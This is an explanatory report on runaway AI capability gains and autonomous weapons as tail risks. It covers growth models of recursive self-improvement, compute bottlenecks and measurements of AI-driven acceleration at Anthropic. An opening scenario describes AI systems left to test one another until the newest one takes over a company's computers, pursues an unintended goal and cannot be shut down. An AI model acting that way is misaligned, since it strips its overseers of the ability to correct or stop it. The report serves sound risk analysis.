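# Runaway AI capability gains and state-built autonomous weapons as tail risks: how seriously to weigh them

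## The two risks, and what makes a risk a tail risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe through runaway capability gains or through autonomous weapons built by states. In a capability explosion, also called an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, so capabilities rise ever faster and the people in charge may lose control of the result. With autonomous weapons, states may hand the use of force to machines that kill on a very large scale, either through errors or through encounters with the other side's machines. Both are often called tail risks, which are outcomes far from the expected one, with a low probability and a very large loss.

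### A developer that cannot keep up with its own systems

Suppose a company has AI systems that can do the work of its research staff. It runs many thousands of copies, which write the code, design the experiments and train the next model. That model is better at this work, so its successor arrives sooner. At first the staff test each generation for months before they trust it with anything important. Then a generation takes three weeks to build, and later four days, but a thorough test still takes months. The company could stop and test, but a rival is close behind, so the staff let the systems test one another. Several generations later, the newest system runs most of the company's computers and pursues a goal its makers never intended, and nobody can shut it down.

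In the runaway scenario, capability gains come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then develop better ones. This process may be partial, with people directing the work, or full, with no people needed. The scenario ends in loss of control, meaning that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. A program that malfunctions for a few hours before an engineer shuts it down does not qualify.

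I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, described runaway capability gains in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all such activities could design better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean the argument chiefly as a warning. The argument does not settle how fast this would happen, since each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

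### Weapons that select their own targets

Suppose two countries dispute a strait. Each keeps a fleet of unmanned boats and drones there, set to attack anything that matches the profile of an enemy missile boat. One night a coastguard cutter's radar echo matches that profile, and a drone sinks the cutter. The other country's drones detect the attack and strike the nearest launchers within seconds, which triggers another round of strikes. No officer on either side has approved any of these shots. By the time the two capitals have worked out what happened, several hundred people are dead, missile batteries are burning on both coasts, and each government has good reason to think the other attacked deliberately. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through steps that neither side meant as an escalation. If the two countries are large powers, the fighting may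 spread well beyond the strait.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or something similar, and it applies force when the readings fit a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person therefore cannot know in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. This is central to the ICRC's objections (ICRC, 2026).

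This definition doesn't depend on what the weapon looks like or whether it uses AI. A landmine qualifies, and so do the automatic guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, when they run in certain modes. A remotely operated drone may not qualify, because its operator may make every decision about targets and force, as the broadcaster A News noted in a November 2026 explainer. Autonomous navigation alone doesn't qualify a weapon. The ICRC also excludes decision-support systems, software that proposes targets or courses of action and leaves the decision to a person.

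Governments have been converging on similar wording. A United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons drafted a *Rolling text* (2025) that describes a system able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A system can still fit this description if a person set the parameters of the target. In September 2026, shortly before the group agreed its final report, the chair told delegates, according to a UN transcript, that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed to do. He also distinguished between soldiers sending a weapon against a particular enemy formation they have picked out and soldiers giving it a class of objects, such as tanks, and leaving it to find its own targets. A weapon used in the second way stays within the definition. The chair later told the preparatory committee for the UN's *Seventh Review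 Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted the report by consensus on 4 September.

### Expected loss, and why some averages mislead

The usual way to compare hazards is by expected loss, the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of its loss. In an imaginary country, falls from ladders kill about 20 people every year. The country also has a virus laboratory, and each year there is a one in 100,000 chance that a leak from it kills two million people; otherwise it kills nobody. Two million divided by 100,000 is 20, so the ladders and the laboratory have the same expected loss of 20 deaths a year.

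A statistician could accurately estimate the average yearly deaths from ladders using a century of records, but no century of records would give a close estimate for the laboratory. The yearly toll from ladders will nearly always be between 10 and 30, and the average over the century will be within about one death of 20. The laboratory will have no leak in 999 of every 1,000 centuries, so the statistician will report an average of zero. In the one remaining century, two million deaths will give an average of 20,000 a year, a thousand times the true average of 20.

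A record with no leaks would not reveal a bad estimate either. If the true chance of a leak were one in 10,000 a year, the expected loss would be ten times as large, yet 99 out of 100 centuries would still pass without a leak.

Ladder deaths have a thin tail, meaning that years far from the average are so rare that they add almost nothing to the total. This is because one person's fall does not cause another's. Infections multiply, so Cirillo and Taleb, in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), reject comparisons of pandemics with car accidents or ladder falls. They argue that pandemics have a fat tail, which means extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average loss.

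The laboratory example is simplified because it allows only one size of disaster, while real losses come in many sizes. A fat tail is usually modelled as a power law, in which the probability of a loss greater than *x* shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*x*^α. A smaller exponent α means a fatter tail. When α is 1, a disaster ten times as large is one-tenth as likely, so disasters that kill between 1 million and 10 million people add as much to the average loss as those that kill between 1,000 and 10,000. Each further tenfold band adds the same amount, so the average is infinite if losses have no upper limit.

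War is the hazard of this kind that matters most for autonomous weapons. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 dead. The data initially suggested an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than are alive. They therefore transformed the data mathematically to remove that upper limit, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. They estimated that the true average was at least 1.5 times the recorded one; a later version of the work, in Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), raises this to at least three times. The recorded average is too low because the worst wars that could happen are mostly missing from any list of wars that did. They also found no trend in large wars over the last 500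 years. Such wars seem to occur at random, with long gaps between them, so several decades without a world war are weak evidence that the danger has fallen.

These figures deserve some caution because historians' death tolls for ancient wars can be wrong by a factor of ten, though Cirillo and Taleb report that their conclusions hold even if a third of the data is missing. The choice of curve is also disputed. Corral reanalysed the pandemic data in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) and found that a distribution without a fat tail in the strict sense could fit them equally well. A few enormous events are seldom enough to decide between such curves. But Corral's alternative still has a far heavier tail than a bell curve, so it also allows for pandemics much larger than the typical one.

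The largest catastrophes pose a further problem, because they can kill everyone who would have recorded them. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a paper on cosmic disasters, warns against taking comfort from the long survival of life on Earth, since no observers ever find that their own species has died out. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to measure how far survivors will underestimate the danger. To take an invented example, if each of a hundred planets has a 50 percent chance of a disaster that kills all the inhabitants nine times in ten, then on average fifty planets suffer it and five of those keep some inhabitants. Five of the 55 planets that still have historians then have a disaster in their records, so the historians put the chance at about 9 percent when it was really 50 percent.

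### What the two risks share, and where they part

In both stories, events move too fast for the people who are supposed to supervise them. The AI company needs months to test systems that gain capabilities in days, and the officers at the strait need minutes to understand an exchange that takes seconds. Having someone present with formal authority to stop the process does not help much in either case.

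The worst outcomes also cannot be undone. People made ladders safer by studying repeated accidents, but nobody can count on a second attempt after losing control of an AI system that outclasses them, or after a war between great powers. Even without a war, weapons spread and states don't get them back. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) quotes an appeal in which the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC president urged states to set limits "before these weapons proliferated beyond control".

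The two risks involve different actors, however. A capability explosion would most likely begin inside a company, among researchers trying to build a better product. States buy autonomous weapons deliberately and are, at least formally, bound by the laws of war.

The two technologies are also at different stages. Countries are already developing and using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. According to the ICRC, militaries generally use them only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and a human operator who can intervene watches almost all of them in real time, with mines a long-standing exception. The same ICRC paper finds that these limits are loosening as armed forces invest in swarms and in offensive weapons with a wider range of targets. AI developers already have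 systems that do part of the work of AI research, but full recursive self-improvement remains a forecast.

The largest difference between the two risks may be the size of the worst case. Relative to world population, the deadliest conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data was the Three Kingdoms wars in China, which began in 184 and killed 19 percent of the people then alive. A future war set off by autonomous weapons could kill a larger share, because nuclear weapons now exist. But losing control of AI systems far more capable than people could in principle kill everyone, or leave the survivors with no say in what happens next, and no past event provides even a rough measure of such a loss.

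### Whether "tail" is the right word

A tail risk is improbable by definition, but forecasters no longer agree that a capability explosion is improbable. Some now consider it the most likely outcome, while others think it remote. The economist Noah Smith summarised the disagreement on his blog Noahpinion in November 2026. The writer Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are among the doubters. They stress that each further gain in AI takes more resources than the last. On the other side, Smith puts METR, which measures what AI systems can do and sees AI already speeding up AI research, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI research to follow the same course as mathematics. Smith thinks the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

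Some of the disagreement is about which event "tail risk" describes. A capability explosion is not yet a catastrophe, just as the existence of autonomous weapons is not yet a war. Someone who gives an explosion a 60 percent chance, and loss of control a 5 percent chance if it happens, puts the chance of disaster by that route at 3 percent. Someone who reverses the two numbers also gets 3 percent, despite disagreeing about how likely each step is. Someone who puts both numbers at 60 percent gets 36 percent, which is too high for a tail risk. Slower routes to disaster would add to these totals, and Smith doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than the rapid progress already under way.

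## When AI that improves AI would run away, and when it would slow down

Suppose a developer has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of an AI system that can do everything its human researchers can. The copies look for ways to get the same performance from less computation, and after six months they have halved the computation each copy needs. The same chips can now run 20,000 copies, or a smaller number of more capable ones. If the developer runs 20,000, twice as many copies work on the next halving, but the first 10,000 have already found the easiest improvements. Progress is speeding up if the next halving takes less than six months and slowing down if it takes longer.

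The developer needs no new chips for this, so the process could run much faster than anyone can build a chip factory. Researchers call the runaway version a software intelligence explosion.

### The growth equation

Most models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

g = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computing power to reach the same capability. Its growth rate is g, R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how well researchers work in parallel. It is usually below one because they duplicate one another's work. At 0.6, doubling research effort speeds up progress by about 52 percent. The exponent β (beta) reflects how fast good ideas run out. At 0.3, each doubling of efficiency slows progress by about 19 percent unless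 research effort grows.

Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. If r is 2, steady progress requires only one doubling of effort for every two doublings of efficiency, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, steady progress requires 1.25 doublings of effort for each doubling of efficiency, so progress slows. In symbols, R rises in proportion to A, so g is proportional to A^(λ−β), which grows with A if r is above one and shrinks if r is below one.

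The table shows what this means when λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | β | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Thousandfold gain after | Model reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 28 months | 32 months |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 45 months | 90 months |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 60 months | never |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 100 months | never |

At r = 2, the first doubling takes 6 months, and the next ones take 4.9, 4.0, 3.2 and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only about 32 months in total.

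The cases look similar at first. Three doublings take about 17 months at r = 1.2 and 20 months at r = 0.8, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a "reproduction number" for AI progress, modelled on the one epidemiologists use for infections. This number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. It can pass one before anyone notices progress accelerating, and progress can be very fast for other reasons while it is still below one.

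### Why infinity is not a forecast

No software can become infinitely efficient, and Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to follow the curve all the way up. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains that physicists often treat an infinity in a model as a sign that the model must fail before that point. He says the date when the AI equation reaches infinity can be read the same way, as a sign that something the equation leaves out must have taken over by then.

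Progress could hit a ceiling for several reasons. The software may approach the best that a given chip can run, the training data may lack information that cleverness can't replace, or the whole approach may stop yielding gains because of some weakness in the system that started it. The equation has no such ceiling, because β slows progress but never stops it.

Still, any ceiling may be high. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assumed that efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion after AI takes over the research. At r = 2, the model reaches a millionfold gain about two weeks before it reaches infinity. So the equation could be accurate for nearly all of a very large rise and wrong only at the end.

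Ord points out that, because A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and the systems need not become more intelligent. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the systems could also work on raising their own intelligence. But unlimited labour from AI like today's might still fail at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, because much recent training relies on such checks. Some measures of capability can also reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, a system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite once it stops making them.

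### The time needed to go round the loop

The equation treats progress as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a better training method speeds up research only after someone has used it to train a model and put that model to work. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and he shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

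He argues that if every trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of trips fit before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, however fast the gains grow. Capability can reach infinity in a finite period only if the time per trip shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, gave an example in 1985. If AI researchers run on computers that double in speed, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. When trip times shrink like this, the gain from each trip does not have to grow, provided the gains still add up without limit.

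Suppose r = 2, but the AI researchers can use their gains only when a new AI model is ready, once every three months, and the gain in each period depends on how efficient the last one was. After 33 months, efficiency has risen about 135-fold, by which time it is already infinite in the smooth model. Progress is still accelerating, and the increase reaches a thousandfold after 42 months, compared with 28 in the smooth model. A fixed generation time therefore removes the infinity and delays the rise by a little over a year. Ord concludes that a strong feedback loop leads by default to growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

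Training time is the best-known reason to expect a minimum length for each loop of AI improving AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered systems that shorten their own training. They add in a summary of the paper that algorithmic improvements have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so developers could keep shortening both. Ord accepts that this could work for a while, but he expects each kind of loop to reach its own minimum length. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but a new method of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, takes months to try out, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so Ord thinks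 they would soon stop producing gains if nothing else changed.

He sketches a plausible course in which progress first speeds up as machines replace people in the loop. It then continues at a steady exponential rate, far faster than today's, because the generation time can't get any shorter. Finally, it levels off near some ceiling. Training time would then limit how fast a capability explosion could go, but we can't infer from it whether one would start.

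### What the data say about r

When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the history of human research, assuming that AI systems doing the same work would face the same returns.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made the simplest version of this calculation. They assumed that software efficiency had tripled every year, and that staff and computing power for experiments had roughly tripled too. That gives an r of 1, exactly on the border. Both figures are uncertain. The paper lists estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. If effort tripled in each case, the lowest estimate implies an r of about 0.4 and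 the highest an r of about 2.1.

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, think the historical evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60 percent chance that progress keeps accelerating after AI fully automates the research. That estimate comes from the ranges they chose for the inputs, which the data do little to narrow. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill found that, in earlier estimates for computer vision, game-playing systems and language models, r had a substantial chance of being above one. They also thought the data were weak and the models misspecified, and called for experiments to settle the question.

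Full automation could matter a great deal even if r is below one, because it would suddenly increase research effort. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on Noahpinion, estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a human one, since it works faster and never stops. With λ at 0.6, fifty times the effort speeds up progress about tenfold. In the r = 0.8 case, a thousandfold gain would then take about ten months instead of 100, even though progress is slowing the whole time. Davidson and Houlden allow for an initial speed-up of twofold to 32-fold. Their simulations give roughly a 60 percent chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one, and a 20 percent chance that ten years would.

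### Computing power for experiments

All this assumes that research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But AI research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. If 20,000 AI researchers have to share the test runs that 10,000 shared before, many of them may have to wait.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of computing power to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power. If σ is above one, the two inputs are substitutes, and researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. If it is below one, they are complements, and extra researchers are of little use without extra experiments. If the two inputs start out equally important and a developer multiplies its researchers by 100 with no new chips,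 research effort rises about thirtyfold when σ is 2. When σ is one-half, it roughly doubles, and adding even more researchers could never more than double it.

In Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, whether the loop can run away depends mainly on σ. If σ is above one, the loop can run away when r is also above one. If σ is below one, it can run away only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a human research team of constant size would eventually produce an explosion on its own, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

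Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and the firms bought much more of it per employee. With raw computing power as the input, the estimate was 2.58, which makes computing power and labor strong substitutes.

Another specification measures the input as the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models, because a test run large enough to be informative in 2016 would reveal little about a 2024 model. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet firms still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as buyers do when they cannot do without something. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable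 from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

The same purchases support opposite answers depending on what counts as an experiment, and the data cannot show which answer is right. No firm had published how it divided its computing power, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm always used one-third as much for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption determines the number of near-frontier experiments for the whole decade, and they warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power in AI, has since estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A different ratio would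 not change the estimate of σ if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the firms knows whether it did.

Eth and Davidson's reply about training time applies here too, because better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability, but not if they have to test their ideas on models near the frontier. Better algorithms also make the frontier model more capable, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same. A more promising way around this limit is for AI systems to become better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests, though Whitfill and Wu's result assumes this doesn't happen.

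Chips could limit progress in another way. Many algorithmic improvements seem to help mainly in large training runs, according to work by Gundlach and colleagues that Cunningham and colleagues find convincing. In an extreme version, better algorithms raise capability only until they have outgrown the computing power available for training, and a purely software-driven explosion would then stall until developers got more chips. There is little historical evidence on how soon that would happen, because developers have never stopped adding chips for long enough to find out.

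### Ideas that get harder to find

Garicano and Imas, who stress that each gain in AI costs more than the last, also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement. According to Noah Smith's summary on Noahpinion, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Whenever β is above zero, each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. This is true in every row of the table above, even the one where efficiency goes to infinity in 32 months, so the rising amount of work does not settle much by itself. The outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and the workforce would grow far faster once software gains could enlarge it. Their model estimate therefore carries more weight than the trend in work per doubling. The estimate makes an explosion less likely, as Smith puts it, but does not exclude one.

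Patel replies that AI research suits AI, because progress comes largely from persistence and from connecting ideas across neighbouring areas, and because researchers can check the results. AI systems have overtaken the best humans within a few years wherever they could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, and he expects the same here. If he is right, AI systems would find ideas that people miss, and an r estimated from human research would be too low. But the analogy with mathematics probably holds better for small gains on a test model than for new designs, which are much harder to check because their merits appear only after a long training run.

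*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a different kind of diminishing return. It compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. Once the robot has stripped those, running it for twice as long adds almost nothing, and people have to pick the rest until a taller robot arrives. Each new model would therefore bring a burst of progress that then fades. The loop can still sustain itself if each burst makes the next robot tall enough, and that depends on how many apples hang just out of reach.

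Their best example is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes through 77 successive records. They credited AI systems with helping on four recent ones. The AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe cut the time by about 1 percent each, for example by replacing slow code with faster library calls. One human invention, a new method for adjusting the model's internal values during training, had cut it by 21 percent. This evidence covers agents of early 2026, and the apple-picking model implies that stronger agents will make improvements that are harder to find.

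### Tasks that resist automation

The loop described so far has AI doing all of the research. If people must still do some of it, their work can hold back the rest. For example, if half the computing cost of a training run comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't, AI can at most halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates while there is room to improve the first part, then stalls as the other part comes to dominate the cost.

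The usual reply is that the human part of research will shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by giving better technology two effects: each chip supplies more AI research, and the share of tasks that only people can do falls. The tasks are complements, so no amount of AI labour on one task can make up for a missing human on another. In a model of this kind, the tasks that need people limit what efficiency gains alone can achieve, and much depends on how quickly AI becomes capable of doing those tasks.

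A bottleneck could also make AI's progress uneven. AI may become excellent at improving algorithms, where it can test ideas quickly, but improve little at messier work that it cannot practise and check. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. But they add that a narrow system might discover, for instance, a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would quickly help with everything else.

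### Chips and money in the loop

Holding the stock of chips fixed isolates the software loop, but AI can also help design chips, and the revenue it earns can buy more of them. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production.

Two feedback loops that would each slow down alone can accelerate when they reinforce each other. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips makes the next month's gain 0.8 percent larger in that field and 0.3 percent larger in the other. Either field alone would slow down, because its gains would grow more slowly than its stock of technology. But if both fields improve by 1 percent, the next month's gain in each is 1.1 percent larger, so growth accelerates.

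Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked this out for a whole economy, in which research in one sector helps research in others and higher output pays for more of it. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. They report in a column on the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough to cross the threshold for explosive growth. Automating a task in computer hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on such growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because ideas have run out more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.

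These thresholds are low partly because the model assumes that AI-performed tasks can make up for scarce human ones. The authors acknowledge this and think bottlenecks are important in reality. With bottlenecks, additional AI workers add less and less to output, and the acceleration fades unless new tasks keep becoming automatable fast enough. An economy just past the threshold might also take many decades to explode. The six-year figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how strongly the loops can reinforce one another. The loops through chips and money are also slower than the software loop because they require new factories and power stations.

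### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also asked how close today's systems are to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips. They multiplied the strengths of three links in the software loop: how much research effort raises efficiency (r), how much efficiency raises capability, and how much capability raises research effort. If the product is above one, the acceleration sustains itself.

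Capability here is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. Gaining one point takes about 15 percent more efficiency. With r at 1, research effort must also rise by about 15 percent to keep progress steady, so the loop sustains itself only if a model one point better makes research at least 15 percent more productive. For comparison, one point separates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.7.

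To estimate the actual figure, they used the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. Studies found no clear productivity benefit from AI at the start of that period. Near its end, Anthropic's staff reported that a related model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, well short of 15 percent. The authors think the staff's figure is very likely too high, which would put the actual gain even further below 15 percent.

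The conclusion is sensitive to r. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, and research effort only threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to roughly 7 percent. The loop would then already sustain itself if the staff's figure is right. If AI has only doubled the staff's productivity, the gain is about 4 percent per point, too little for the loop to sustain itself at either value of r. The 9 percent figure is an average over a period in which AI went from little measurable use to heavy use, so the latest models may well add more per point.

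Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Naam, too, says that better data could change the result. Two of Cunningham's group, writing for METR, called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

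In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, which would strengthen the loop. But it also means research effort has been growing faster than the threefold rate in their calculation. Unless efficiency gains have sped up to match, r is lower than they assumed.

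## What the measurements show about AI speeding up its own development

Outsiders have had little chance to check whether efficiency gains sped up to match, because the companies keep most of the relevant figures private. Anthropic let METR's staff study its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and that most of the speedup probably came from using AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

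### Two years of progress in one

METR received test scores for unreleased Anthropic models and company data on gains in training efficiency, headcount, computing power, spending on AI agents, and how much code staff produced. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Its main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

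METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. More compute would be the ordinary explanation, since a bigger training run usually produces a better model, whoever designed it.

The estimate depends heavily on a few recent models. Anthropic's own figure, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could still show a single jump, at the Mythos model, with the usual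 pace before and after. A single jump would be much less worrying than a lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make a single jump less plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can test them.

The estimated speedup also depends on which date is chosen as the start of the fast period. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it calculated the speedup from two starting points. If the fast period began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth had risen from 15.5 index points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth had risen to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The later start leaves so few models in the fast period that one unusually good model can dominate the result. METR's estimate, which draws on six more months of models, is close to the lower factor.

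METR may also have overstated the acceleration because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow, a possibility METR itself raises. Ramez Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. Catching up is easier than leading because others have already shown which methods work. If he is right, Anthropic's pace may drop now that it has few competitors left to learn from, and the 1.9 figure would be weak evidence of how fast the best AI in the world is improving.

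Progress can also speed up because people find a better method, without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Those models arrived during METR's baseline period, so they cannot easily explain a further speed-up after October 2025.

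The confidence interval reflects only the scatter of the scores around the fitted lines, so it doesn't account for any of these problems. METR's overall judgement is therefore less precise, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff on the project favour "about twice", but they report considerable disagreement.

All of this evidence comes from tasks whose results someone can check. A model can score higher on the index by getting better at fixing bugs or solving mathematics problems, yet remain poor at deciding which research project is worth a year's work. METR says this focus could make the acceleration look larger than it is. It also says the estimate might be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

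### Why faster staff do not mean equally fast progress

Infobae reports that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though METR stresses how uncertain this is. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80 percent of that is about 0.7. AI's help alone would then bring progress to about 1.7 times the old pace.

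Anthropic's staff would have to become much more than 1.7 times as productive to speed up software progress 1.7-fold, because research also needs computing power for experiments. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by both people and AI, and compute is the computing power available for research. In this model, if compute stays the same, doubling labour speeds up progress by only 46 percent, and a 1.7-fold speedup requires about 2.6 times as much labour.

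Even that is too low if part of the progress comes from larger training runs. Suppose better software produced half of Anthropic's progress at the old pace and growing training compute produced the other half. If the compute half continues at the same rate, software progress must become 2.4 times as fast for total progress to become 1.7 times as fast. The table shows how much research labour would have to increase in each case.

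| Speed-up in overall progress | Labour needed if all progress is software | Labour needed if half is software |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.7 | 2.6 times | 4.9 times |
| 1.9 | 3.2 times | 6.5 times |
| 3 | 7.4 times | 19 times |

METR regarded a marked acceleration as surprising because progress depends heavily on training compute and other inputs have diminishing returns. Those other inputs would have to grow a great deal to double the overall pace.

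The table also helps interpret the staff's own reports. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, employees using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had reported about half that. In Greenblatt's model, a twelvefold rise in labour would speed up software progress 3.9-fold, and overall progress about 2.5-fold if software accounts for half of it. Reading the polls as a twelvefold speed-up of Anthropic's progress would therefore overstate it by a factor of three to five, even if every employee had answered accurately.

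There is little reason to think they did. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast still waits for the same training run to finish. People also take on work they would have skipped without AI, which is usually worth less. In METR's (2026) survey of AI use, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

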